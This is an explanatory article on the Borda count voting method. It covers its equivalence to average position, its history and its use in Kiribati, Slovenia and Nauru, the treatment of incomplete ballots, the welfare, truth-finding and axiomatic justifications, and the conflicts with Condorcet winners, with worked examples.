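# The Borda count: average position, Condorcet winners and repeated strategic voting

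## How the Borda count works

The Borda count is a voting method for choosing one winner from several candidates. Every voter ranks all the candidates, each place in the ranking is worth a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. The points fall by the same amount from each place to the next, so the winner is also the candidate with the best average position on the ballots. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French naval officer and scientist. The Borda winner can lose a head-to-head vote against another candidate, and theorists have argued since Borda's time about how much that matters.

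### Ballots, points and majorities

An election has n voters and m candidates. A ballot is one voter's ranking of all the candidates, without ties, and a profile is the full collection of ballots.

A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points to each place on the ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. Such a rule can be written as a list of numbers from first place to last. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) requires only that the numbers never increase down the list. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) also requires first place to earn more points than last place, which excludes the rule under which all candidates always tie. With m candidates, the Borda count is the list m−1, m−2, ..., 0. A candidate therefore gets one point from each ballot for every rival ranked below it, and its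 Borda score is the total over all ballots.

Plurality and veto are the two extremes among scoring rules, and *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015) lists both alongside the Borda count. Plurality, the ordinary "vote for one" system, uses the scores 1, 0, …, 0, so only first places count. Veto uses the scores 1, …, 1, 0, so each ballot in effect votes against one candidate.

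Unlike the Borda count, a majority comparison involves only two candidates at a time, and the one whom more voters rank higher wins. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every rival in these comparisons. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and contemporary of Borda. An election may have no Condorcet winner. For example, if three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

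### The five-voter election

In the five-voter election, three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. First place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| Candidate | Three voters | Two voters | Borda score | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 3×2 + 2×0 = 6 | (3×1 + 2×3) / 5 = 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 | (3×2 + 2×1) / 5 = 1.6 |
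| C | 3rd | 2nd | 3×0 + 2×1 = 2 | (3×3 + 2×2) / 5 = 2.6 |

B wins the Borda count by one point. But A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner, and a majority of voters rank A first. B beats C by 5 votes to 0. No voter ranks B below second, while two of the five rank A last.

The winner on these ballots depends on how many points each position earns. Under plurality, A wins with 3 votes to B's 2. Under veto, B wins because no voter puts B last. If first place earns 1 point, second place s points and last place 0, with s between 0 and 1, then A gets 3 points and B gets 2 + 3s, so B beats A when s exceeds one third. The Borda count spaces the points equally, which makes s = 1/2, so B wins.

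### Why points and average position agree

Average position is a candidate's mean rank over all ballots, with 1 the best, so a "high" average position means a small number. That B leads on both measures in the table is no accident. Write r for a candidate's place on a given ballot. The ballot gives that candidate m − r points. Add this up over all n ballots:

$$\text{Borda score} = nm - (\text{sum of the candidate's places})$$

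Divide by n and rearrange:

$$\text{average position} = m - \frac{\text{Borda score}}{n}$$

For B this gives 3 − 7/5 = 1.6, as in the table. Since m and n are the same for every candidate, ranking the candidates by points gives the same order as ranking them by average position. A lead of one point is a lead of 1/n of a place in average position, which is a fifth of a place here.

A complete count can be checked by averaging the candidates' average positions. The result must be (m+1)/2, which is 2 in the five-voter election, because the places on each ballot run from 1 to m. The Borda winner's average position can never be worse than (m+1)/2.

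With m candidates and n voters, Borda's own version gave 1 point for last place and m for first. Compared with starting at 0, this adds n points to every candidate's total, so the ranking stays the same. The formula for average position becomes m + 1 − (score / n). Borda saw that the change made no difference and remarked that the starting value and step size could be chosen freely.

The steps do have to be equal, though, and Borda had to justify this. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, recounts his argument that if a voter ranks A over B over C, nothing in the ranking shows that the voter puts B closer to A than to C, so the two gaps should be treated as equal. Reilly finds this unconvincing, and it is a weak argument if the points are supposed to measure how strongly voters feel. The identity above does not depend on it, because average position is calculated from the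 ballots alone.

### History and public use

People have invented the method more than once. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher, described an equivalent procedure for electing an abbess in a novel of 1283. In the 1430s the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa described the points system and argued unsuccessfully for using it to elect Holy Roman Emperors. Borda's paper to the French Academy of Sciences is given three different dates because he is supposed to have presented the idea in 1770, and the paper came out in 1784 in the Academy's volume for 1781. Borda criticized plurality voting by showing that a candidate who would beat every other in pairs can lose a plurality election, and that one who would lose every pair can win it. Condorcet objected that Borda's remedy let irrelevant candidates affect the result, and wanted to compare candidates pair by pair instead. The Academy used the count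 for its own elections for some years around 1800. By the 1950s, Reilly writes, almost nobody remembered the debate. Duncan Black's *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958) revived it.

Governments have rarely used the method, and three cases account for most of what scholars know about it in public elections. In Kiribati, a Pacific state independent since 1979, members of parliament used it to pick the nominees for president. Each member ranked four names, which earned 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. PacLII's *Election of the Beretitenti (Amendment) Act 2002* (2002) shows how that ended: in October 2002 parliament replaced the count with two rounds of single votes, to make the selection "more straightforward". Slovenia, under a law of 1992, elected two of its ninety deputies by Borda count, one for the Italian minority and one for the Hungarian. According to GOV.SI's *Elections to the National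 Assembly*, an amendment of February 2021 dropped the method because it was too complex. Voters for those two seats now circle a single name, under the *National Assembly Election Act* as it stood in February 2024. (Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, still describe both countries as users.)

Nauru, a small Pacific state, has elected its parliament by a variant of the Borda count since 1971. International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* classifies the system as a modified Borda count under Nauru's Electoral Act of 2016.

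Kiribati, Slovenia and Nauru each departed from the textbook method in a way that breaks the link between a candidate's score and average position. In 1991, Kiribati's members of parliament ranked only four of the eight prospective candidates, so each ballot gave no points to half of them. Slovenia's voters could leave candidates unranked, and Nauru changed the number of points for each rank.

### Incomplete ballots

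When a voter ranks only some of the candidates, the Borda count needs a rule for assigning points to the ballot. *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* takes three such rules from earlier work by the computer scientists Nina Narodytska and Toby Walsh. Suppose a voter ranks three of five candidates. The points below come from an example in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*.

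| Scheme | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Each unranked candidate | Total on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding up | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Rounding down | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Averaging | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |

Rounding up treats both missing candidates as if they had come fifth. Rounding down also gives them zero points but lowers the other candidates' scores, so the voter's favourite earns only what second place earns on a full ballot. Averaging splits the points for the unused places, 1 and 0, equally between the missing candidates.

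Of these, only averaging preserves the identity, and only if we treat the two missing candidates as sharing fourth and fifth place, which puts each at position 4.5. Each then gets 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 points, as in the table. Ties higher up work the same way. If a voter ranks two of four candidates equal first, they share the 3 points and 2 points for first and second place, so each gets 2.5 points and has position 1.5.

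The choice of scheme can decide an election. In the earlier five-voter election, if the three voters who like A best list only A and the other two still rank B, C, A, then A wins by 6 points to B's 4 with rounding up and by 6 to 5.5 with averaging. With rounding down, each of the three short ballots gives A only one point, and B wins by 4 to 3.

Fox and Bruyns favour averaging, which they credit to the philosopher Michael Dummett, because every ballot then contributes the same number of points. They object that rounding up and rounding down give a voter who ranks fewer candidates less say in the totals. This objection is fair in long races, where a full ranking is a lot to ask. The 2021 ballot for mayor of East Hampton, for example, may have had as many as 66 candidates. Rounding up also rewards voters for ranking only their favourite, and averaging reduces that reward without removing it.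 The names of these methods can be confusing. Fox and Bruyns call rounding down the "modified Borda count", while *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) calls their "averaged Borda count" the "average score modified Borda count".

When voters leave some candidates unranked, the candidates' average positions can't be calculated from their point totals alone, because the totals also depend on how many candidates each voter ranked. Slovenia's 2008 election for the Italian minority's seat is an example. Under the former *National Assembly Elections Act*, a first place earned as many points as there were candidates on the ballot paper, and each place after that earned one point less. According to *National communities*, a results page from the state election commission (DVK), five candidates stood and 1,337 voters cast valid ballots. If every voter had ranked all five candidates,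 each ballot would have carried 15 points, for a total of 20,055, but the published totals add up to 15,137. Roberto Battelli won with 3,896 points. The formula for Borda's original scale would put his average position at 6 − 3,896/1,337, or about 3.09. That is worse than the midpoint of 3, which is impossible for a winner when all ballots are complete.

### Unequal steps

Nauru avoids the problem of incomplete ballots by rejecting nearly all of them. Under its Electoral Act, as published by PacLII, a database of Pacific law, a ballot is valid only if the voter ranks every candidate, though one blank is allowed and counts as last place. Unlike the standard Borda count, Nauru's system gives 1 point for a first preference, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third, and so on. Constituencies return two, three or four members, and the candidates with the highest totals win the seats. Nauruans call this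 the Dowdall system, after Desmond Dowdall, the Secretary for Justice who persuaded the cabinet to adopt it.

With three candidates, the step from first place to second is worth half a point and the step from second to third only a sixth. Apply this to the five-voter election, for a single seat. A gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 1/3, or about 3.67. B gets 2 × 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 3.5, and C gets 2. A wins, although B still has the best average position on exactly the same ballots. (Rescaled so that first place earns 1 and last place 0, Nauru's second place is worth a quarter of a point, which is below the one third that B needs.)

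Reilly calls the Nauruan system much more majoritarian than a standard Borda count because it takes two second preferences or three third preferences to match one first preference. Reilly also describes the points as shrinking exponentially, but they shrink more slowly than that. In a ten-candidate race, a last preference is worth a tenth of a first preference. If the points halved at each place, it would be worth about a five-hundredth.

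Baseball's Most Valuable Player award also uses unequal steps between places. Voters rank ten players, and Fox and Bruyns give the points as 14 for first place, then 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1, so the step from second to first is five points and every other step is one. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* calls a scoring rule convex if its steps never get smaller towards the top of the ballot. The Borda count is the convex rule whose steps are all equal, which makes its score a measure of average position.

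## What average position measures and why one might want it

### The chance of beating a random rival

A ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, so there are two ways to add up a Borda score. One goes ballot by ballot. The other takes the rivals one at a time and counts, for each, the voters who prefer the candidate to that rival. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. Then

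$$\text{Borda score of } x = \sum_{y \neq x} N(x, y)$$

Both routes count the same events, namely every case of some voter placing x above some rival. For the five-voter election (three ballots A, B, C and two B, C, A) the counts are:

| Candidate | Voters who prefer it to A | to B | to C | Borda score | Score divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
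| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0.2 |

The 10 in the last column is n(m−1), the number of ways to pair one of the five voters with one of a candidate's two rivals. The last column is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers the candidate to a randomly chosen rival, which is 70% for B. Average position gives the same information on another scale, since it equals m minus (m−1) times this probability. For B that is 3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.6, as before.

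The idea goes back to Borda's own paper, which set out two ways of finding the true majority choice, one using places on the ballot and one using votes between pairs of candidates. *Mathematical derivation of an election system* (1953) presents that paper to modern readers.

Counting opponents as well as supporters is often useful. The margin of x over y is N(x, y) − N(y, x), and in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, Goto and Nakada (2026) define a candidate's centred score as the sum of its margins over all rivals. This equals twice the Borda score minus n(m−1), so it ranks the candidates in the same order. A's margins are +1 and +1, for a centred score of 2. B's are −1 and +5, for a score of 4, and C's are −1 and −5, for a score of −6. Centred scores always add up to zero, and a candidate with a positive score has a better than even chance of being ranked above a random rival by a random voter.

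The Borda score also measures how far the voters are from all ranking a candidate first. Moving a candidate from place r to the top of a ballot takes r − 1 swaps of neighbouring candidates. Across all the ballots, A needs 4 swaps, B needs 3 and C needs 8, which is 10 minus the Borda score in each case. Farkas and Nitzan proved in 1979 that the Borda winner always needs the fewest swaps. *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé, 2026) takes this result as one of the method's two essential properties.

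Comparing a candidate with "a random rival" means choosing to give every rival the same weight, including hopeless candidates and near-copies of one another. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, regards this as a severe defect and proposes weights that depend on the ballots.

### Why the steps must be equal

Only the Borda count's points let us calculate a candidate's score from pairwise counts alone. A comparison of two elections with two voters each shows why.

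| | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| Election 1 | A, C, B | B, C, A |
| Election 2 | C, B, A | A, B, C |

In both elections every pair of candidates splits the voters one to one, so the pairwise counts are identical. But C comes second twice in Election 1, and first and last in Election 2. If C's score depends only on the pairwise counts, two second places must be worth as much as a first and a last, so the value of a second place must be halfway between theirs.

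The same argument works with more candidates. If all the ballots are identical except in three neighbouring places, and those places are filled as in the two elections above, the pairwise counts again agree. Twice the points for the middle place must then equal the sum of the points for the places on either side, so the step above the middle place equals the step below it. This holds for every three neighbouring places on the ballot, so all the steps are equal.

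Under plurality, C gets no votes in Election 1 and one vote in Election 2. A supporter of plurality may think this is right and that the pairwise counts have lost something important. The algebra shows what the Borda score measures, but not that the candidate with the highest score should win. Theorists have offered three arguments for that claim.

### The argument from welfare

Suppose each voter gets some utility from each candidate, meaning a number for how good that candidate's victory would be for the voter. A good voting method, on this view, elects the candidate with the highest total utility. Ballots don't report utilities, so the best a method can do is to choose the candidate whose total is highest in expectation, given the rankings. The case for the Borda count needs these premises:

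1. Utilities are comparable between voters, and the total is what matters.
2. Every voter's utility for every candidate is an independent draw from the same uniform distribution, say between 0 and 1.
3. The profile is truthful: each ballot states the voter's real preferences.

One voter's utilities for m candidates are random points that cut the interval from 0 to 1 into m + 1 gaps. By symmetry, each gap has the same expected length, 1/(m+1). The voter's favourite therefore has an expected utility of m/(m+1), the second choice (m−1)/(m+1), and so on down to 1/(m+1) for the last. With three candidates, the expected utilities are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

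Since voters are independent, nobody else's ballot tells us anything more about this voter's utilities. We can simply add up over the n ballots:

$$\text{expected total utility of } x = \frac{\text{Borda score of } x + n}{m+1}$$

In the five-voter election this gives 2.75 for A, 3.0 for B and 1.75 for C. Under these premises, the candidate with the highest Borda score has the highest expected total on every profile, so no method that uses only rankings can do better on average.

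Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, began this line of work by measuring how effectively voting systems represent voters' preferences. Weber found the Borda count "markedly more effective" than ordinary single-vote elections with three or more candidates, and essentially as good as any voting system can be with many candidates. Weber's proof that it is the best scoring rule held only in the limit. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, removed that restriction by proving that for any number of voters and candidates, and any distribution of utilities, the best method is a positional scoring rule whose points are the expected utilities at each rank. Craig Boutilier and co-authors reached a similar result in 2015. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) criticizes this approach because the points are tailored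 to one specific distribution.

So the assumption of a uniform distribution matters a lot. The table below applies the formula of Apesteguia and colleagues to three candidates under four distributions. With first place again worth 1 point and last place 0, B beats A in the five-voter election only if second place is worth more than a third of a point.

| Distribution of utilities | Expected utility of 1st, 2nd and 3rd choice | Best value for second place | Five-voter winner |
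|---|---|---|---|
| Density rising in a straight line from 0 to 1 | 0.86, 0.69, 0.46 | 4/7 | B |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 1/2 | B |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1.83, 0.83, 0.33 | 1/3 | A and B tie |
| Pareto with exponent 3, starting at 1 | 2.03, 1.35, 1.13 | 1/4 | A |

In the first row, most candidates are fairly good for most voters. The good ones have similar utilities and the larger differences are near the bottom, so the best points are closer to veto. In the last two rows, high utilities are rare and a voter's favourite tends to stand out, so the best points are closer to plurality. The bottom row gives the same points Nauru uses for a three-candidate race. Whether A or B should win depends on how much voters like each candidate, which the ballots don't show.

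With three candidates, any symmetric distribution of utilities puts the middle utility halfway between the outer two on average. If first place is worth one point and last place zero, the best rule therefore gives second place exactly half a point, as the Borda count does. With four candidates, symmetry doesn't guarantee equal steps. If utilities follow a normal distribution, the three steps average about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73 standard deviations, so the best rule has larger gaps in points between first and second and between third and last than between second and third.

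Independence between voters is harder to accept. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, let one voter's utilities for different candidates be correlated, and a scoring rule is still best, but they need the voters to be independent of each other and call this assumption "quite misaligned with reality". It also has an odd consequence. If everyone's utilities are independent draws from one distribution, no candidate is better than any other for people in general. In a large electorate the average utility per voter comes out nearly the same for all of them, and every voting method, including a random choice, approaches the same average welfare. The theorem ranks methods by the small differences that remain. In real elections some candidates are better for nearly everyone, or better for one large bloc, and there the proof doesn't apply. (The count may still do well there. When Armstrong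 and Mattei placed voters and candidates at random in a cube, with utility falling with distance, the Borda points performed almost exactly as well as the best points a computer search could find.)

The theorem doesn't account for differences in how strongly voters feel, because it replaces each voter's actual utilities with an average for the rank. In a particular election, that average can be badly wrong. Suppose the three A-voters give A a utility of 1, B 0.1 and C 0, while the other two give B 1, C 0.9 and A 0.8. The ballots are the same as in the five-voter election, so B wins the count, even though A's total utility is 4.6 and B's is 2.3.

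A voting method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the elected candidate's. As Armstrong and Mattei recall, Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit. In the five-voter example, if the three A-voters care only about A and the other two hardly care about anything, the total utility of B, the Borda winner, can be as close to zero as we like.

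Noise in the ballots, oddly enough, puts a limit on the damage. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies large elections in which a voter fills the ballot from the top, with better-liked candidates more likely to be picked next, and a parameter β sets how closely the choices follow the utilities. The Borda count's distortion is then at most

$$\beta \, \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

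which is about 2.2 for β = 1 and 5.1 for β = 5. A lower bound of roughly β shows that the formula is nearly tight when β is large. The reason is that voters who barely prefer B to A will often rank them the wrong way round, while voters with a strong preference rarely will. The share of ballots with B above A then says something about intensity. As β grows the ballots become more accurate, this information disappears, and the guarantee goes with it.

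### The argument from finding the truth

Some votes are attempts to get an answer right. A panel of doctors choosing among diagnoses, for example, disagrees about a fact, not about what its members want. Condorcet treated voting this way, and the economist Peyton Young returned to the idea in 1988. Young assumed that the candidates have a true order of merit and that all orders are equally likely before the vote. He also assumed that each voter judges each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability p, a little above one half, and that all these judgements are independent. He then asked which candidate is most likely to be the best.

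Write p = 1/2 + ε. A possible true order becomes more likely with every judgement that agrees with it and less likely with every one that disagrees. When ε is small, the effect is close to proportional to the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements. Now add up the likelihoods of all the orders that have x on top. Any two other candidates, y and z, appear in the order y, z in half of these and in the order z, y in the other half, so the judgements about y and z cancel. Only the comparisons between x and its rivals remain:

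$$P(x \text{ is best}) \approx \frac{1}{m}\left(1 + 2\varepsilon \times \text{centred score of } x\right)$$

The candidate with the highest centred score, the Borda winner, is the most likely to be the best. For the five-voter election with p = 0.51, the formula gives B a 36% chance of being the best.

With three candidates there are only six possible orders, so we can also work out the exact probabilities:

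| Chance that each judgement is right | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 34.7% | 35.9% | 29.4% |
| 55% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 16.0% |
| 70% | 62.0% | 37.4% | 0.5% |

B is more likely than A to be the best candidate until the voters are right about 59.4% of the time, after which A is more likely. When judgements are reliable, one order (here A, B, C) becomes far more likely than the rest, so the candidate at the top of it is also the most likely to be the best. If there is a Condorcet winner, it comes first in the most likely order.

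The larger the electorate, the closer p must be to one half for the argument to hold. If the five ballots become 5,000, with 3,000 independent voters ranking A, B, C and 2,000 ranking B, C, A, then B is the better bet only when p is below about 50.01%, rather than 59.4%. Young's result therefore supports the Borda winner for a small panel facing a very hard question, but in a large election it supports the Condorcet winner unless the voters' judgments are barely better than chance.

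A different model of error removes the restriction. Suppose each voter is half as likely to put the truly best candidate second as first, half as likely to put it third as second, and so on, with the other candidates in random order. Each place down a ballot then halves the likelihood that a candidate is the best, so the candidate with the best average position is the most likely to be the best. This holds exactly for any number of voters, and for any other constant fraction below 1. If the fraction changes from place to place, the best points to assign have unequal steps, so, as with welfare, each set of points depends on an assumption to justify it.

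Correlated errors cause trouble in either model. Suppose the two voters who put B first both took their ranking from the same newspaper. As evidence, their ballots amount to one, which leaves four ballots in total and puts A ahead of B by 6 points to 5. Similar candidates create the same problem within a single ballot. A voter who overrates one is likely to overrate the other, so beating both is weaker evidence than beating two unrelated rivals, but the count still awards two points. In most political elections, the first premise, that there is a best candidate to find, is also in doubt because voters want different things.

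### The argument from axioms

Young had earlier, in 1974, taken a route that needs no assumptions about utilities or errors. The method is to list properties that a voting rule ought to have and prove that only one rule has them all. The rule must work for any number of voters and may declare a tie. Goto and Nakada and Suzuki and colleagues both start from Young's four axioms, which in plain words are:

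- Neutrality: the candidates' names don't matter. If all the voters exchange A and B on their ballots, A and B exchange places in the result.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters each hold an election and some candidates win in both, then exactly those candidates win when the groups vote together.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- Cancellation: if every pair of candidates splits the voters evenly, all the candidates tie.

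The Borda count satisfies all four conditions. Neutrality and faithfulness are obvious. Consistency holds because the scores of two groups add up, and cancellation holds because a candidate whose margins are all zero has a centred score of zero.

The surprising half of the theorem is that no other rule satisfies its conditions. The first step of a proof is to show that any rule satisfying them can depend only on margins. Suppose two profiles, P and Q, have the same margins, and let P′ be P with every ballot reversed. P′ and Q together have margins of zero, so all candidates tie by cancellation, and by consistency adding P′ and Q to P leaves P's winners unchanged. P and P′ together also have margins of zero, so adding them to Q leaves Q's winners unchanged. Both additions produce the same combined electorate, so P and Q must have the same winners.

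Next, consider groups of ballots that form a cycle, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each candidate holds each place once, so by neutrality they all tie, and by consistency adding such a group to an election doesn't change the result. Removing the cycles from the margins leaves only the centred scores. Faithfulness then determines whether the highest or lowest score wins.

This argument may not persuade someone who doesn't already like the Borda count. Neutrality and faithfulness are very weak demands. Consistency is stronger, but every positional scoring rule satisfies it, including plurality and veto. Cancellation is the condition that singles out equal steps. In Election 1 above, one voter ranks A, C, B and the other ranks B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly, so cancellation requires a three-way tie, and the Borda count is the only scoring rule that produces one. A supporter of plurality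 could reasonably say that A and B should tie ahead of C, because each is somebody's first choice. A supporter of veto could also reasonably elect C, the only candidate whom nobody ranks last.

Cancellation treats one voter's preference for A over B as an exact offset to another's preference for B over A, even if the first voter puts the two at opposite ends of a long ballot and the second puts them side by side. That is very close to assuming that only pairwise counts matter, and the two-voter elections have already shown that pairwise counts lead to equal steps. The theorem is still useful, since it locates the disagreement precisely. Anyone who accepts consistency and rejects the Borda count has to say why opposed comparisons should not offset each other. (Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, derives the count from a different set of axioms, chosen to leave room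 for intensity of preference.)

### The mean ignores spread

The Borda count treats two candidates with the same average position as equals, even if voters ranked them very differently. If 100 voters all put M second out of three, M's average position is 2. If 50 of them put L first and 50 put L last, L's average position is also 2, so M and L tie even though half the voters put L last. People often recommend the Borda count as a way to elect the candidate whom voters dislike least. B's win in the five-voter election fits that description, but the tie between M and L does not.

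One more vote at the top is enough to separate them:

| Candidate | 51 voters | 49 voters | Borda score | Average position | Last places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1st | 3rd | 102 | 1.98 | 49 |
| M | 2nd | 2nd | 100 | 2.00 | 0 |
| K | 3rd | 1st | 98 | 2.02 | 51 |

L wins the Borda count although 49 of the 100 voters put L last and nobody puts M last. So the Borda count doesn't always elect the "least disliked" candidate, if that means the one with the fewest last places. The veto rule elects that candidate.

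Two weaker claims are true. The Borda winner is the candidate whom voters place below a rival the fewest times in total, which restates the pairwise reading. Also, a candidate whom more than half the voters rank last cannot win. Even if all the other voters ranked that candidate first, its average position would be worse than (m+1)/2, and the winner's average position is never worse than that. The example of L shows that this threshold can't be much lower than half.

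Head-to-head comparisons don't recover the information about spread that average position loses. Any method that uses only pairwise counts, including a search for the Condorcet winner, must treat C the same in Elections 1 and 2, although C's places are spread out in only one of them.

A society that cares about how utility is spread among voters should therefore choose different points, and the welfare results indicate roughly which. With uniform utilities and three candidates, second place should be worth half a point if the aim is to maximise total utility. Armstrong and Mattei also study the product of the voters' utilities, which falls when a few voters do very badly. Their formula for maximising it makes second place worth two thirds of a point in a large electorate. If only the worst-off voter counts, an approximation by Apesteguia and colleagues gives three quarters. In the 100-voter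 election, M overtakes L once second place is worth more than 0.51, so the two-thirds and three-quarters rules both elect M.

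## Why the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner can differ

A Condorcet winner needs only positive head-to-head margins, however small. The Borda order depends on the centred score, which is the sum of the margins, so a large win over one rival can make up for a narrow defeat by another. In the five-voter election (three ballots A, B, C and two B, C, A) the margins are:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Centred score |
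|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B | −1 | – | +5 | +4 |
| C | −1 | −5 | – | −6 |

B's five-vote win over C outweighs its one-vote defeat by A.

On any ballot, the higher of two candidates gains one point on the lower, plus one more for each candidate ranked between them. Three voters put A directly above B, so A gains 3 points on B. The other two put B above A with C in between, so B gains 4 points on A and leads by one. If those two voters had ranked B, A, C instead, A would have won by a point. The result between A and B therefore depends on where those two voters rank C, who has no chance of winning, and the two camps disagree mainly about whether it should.

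A Condorcet winner's centred score is positive, so it always has a better than average Borda score and can't come last. The elimination methods described later rely on this. By the same reasoning, a candidate who loses every comparison can't win the Borda count.

Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, used a technique from electrical circuit analysis to split each margin into two parts. One part reflects the difference in Borda scores, and the other runs round the candidates in a cycle. With three candidates, the Borda part of A's margin over B is a third of the difference between their centred scores, or (2 − 4)/3 = −2/3. The cyclic part is a third of the sum of the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A, or (1 + 5 − 1)/3 = 5/3. The two parts add up to +1, the actual margin. So A's majority over B comes entirely from the cyclic part, even though these ballots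 contain no majority cycle. In a three-candidate race, the Borda and Condorcet winners can differ only when the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh the Borda part.

### How large a majority can lose

A is the first choice of 60% of the voters and still loses. To see how far this can go, suppose a share p of the voters rank a candidate X first. The worst case for X is that everyone else ranks X last and all the voters agree on the best of the other candidates, Y. X's supporters then put Y second and the rest put Y first. Per voter, the scores are

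$$X: \; p(m-1) \qquad\qquad Y: \; p(m-2) + (1-p)(m-1) = m-1-p$$

X wins if p(m−1) is greater than m − 1 − p, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{m-1}{m}$$

This is the worst case for X, because X never scores less than p(m−1) and no rival scores more than m − 1 − p. Baharad and Nitzan calculated the threshold in 2002 as two thirds with three candidates, 75% with four and 90% with ten. The five-voter election is exactly this worst case, and A's 60% falls short of two thirds.

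*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* gives the equivalent threshold for every scoring rule. If D is the gap in points between first and last place and d the gap between first and second, a candidate ranked first by more than D/(D + d) of voters is certain to win. Plurality has D = d, so more than half is enough. Veto has d = 0, so no majority short of unanimity guarantees a win. For Nauru's points, d is 1/2 and D is always below 1, so two thirds of the first preferences guarantee a win however many candidates stand.

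A majority may care more about keeping a candidate out than about getting one in. On that measure plurality and the Borda count change places:

| Rule | Share of voters that can guarantee their favourite's election | Share that can guarantee their least favourite's defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | more than 1/2 | more than (m−1)/m |
| Borda count | more than (m−1)/m | more than 1/2 |

For this reason *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* places the Borda count among the best rules for protecting minorities. But the Borda count can also elect a minority's first choice over candidates the majority prefers. In one of the paper's examples, 29 voters rank A, B, C, D and 28 rank B, A, C, D, while 22 rank C, D, A, B and 21 rank C, D, B, A. A majority of 57 prefers both A and B to both C and D, but C wins the Borda count with 186 points to A's 165 and B's 163. C also wins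 under plurality. A majority that ranks the same k of the m candidates on top, in any order, is sure of electing one of them only if its share of the voters exceeds (2m − k − 1)/(2m), which is 62.5% here.

### Condorcet's 81 voters

A supporter of A in the five-voter election could blame the points. If second place were worth less than a third of a first place, A would win. Condorcet constructed an election in 1785 that closes off this escape:

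| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. Counting places shows why other points don't help:

| Candidate | First places | Second places | Last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 |
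| B | 39 | 31 | 11 |

If first place earns 1 point, second place s and last place 0, A gets 31 + 39s and B gets 39 + 31s. B therefore leads by 8(1 − s) whenever second place is worth less than first. If the two are worth the same, as under the veto rule, A and B tie. Peter Fishburn generalised the example in 1974, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* recounts. For any number m of candidates from three upwards, there is an election in which at least m − 2 of them outscore the Condorcet winner under every scoring rule that gives fewer points for each lower place. No scoring rule, including the Borda count, therefore always elects the Condorcet winner.

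The mathematician Donald Saari uses the same ballots to argue for B. He treats 30 of the voters, ten each with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, as cancelling out, as in the proof of Young's theorem. Three more voters, one each with the rankings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C, cancel out in the same way. The remaining 48 voters all rank C last and prefer B to A by 28 to 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Saari's work the most persuasive case against always electing the Condorcet winner.

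I doubt it would persuade a majoritarian, though. The 30 voters in the first group are evenly balanced when all three candidates are considered together, but they prefer A to B by 20 to 10, and a majoritarian thinks voters should be compared on just those two.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that if a method always elects the Condorcet winner, adding groups of voters whose rankings cancel out in Saari's sense can change its result. Accepting Saari's cancellation therefore means rejecting the requirement that a method always elect the Condorcet winner.

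The philosopher Mathias Risse (2005) argues in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* that neither side has an argument that should convince the other, because each method maximises something worth having. The Borda count finds the candidate with the most support across the ballots, while Risse's majoritarian alternative finds the ranking with the most support across the pairwise votes. For the 81 voters, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 41 + 60 + 69 = 170 of the pairwise votes and B, A, C with 169, so his method puts A first.

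### Who else is standing

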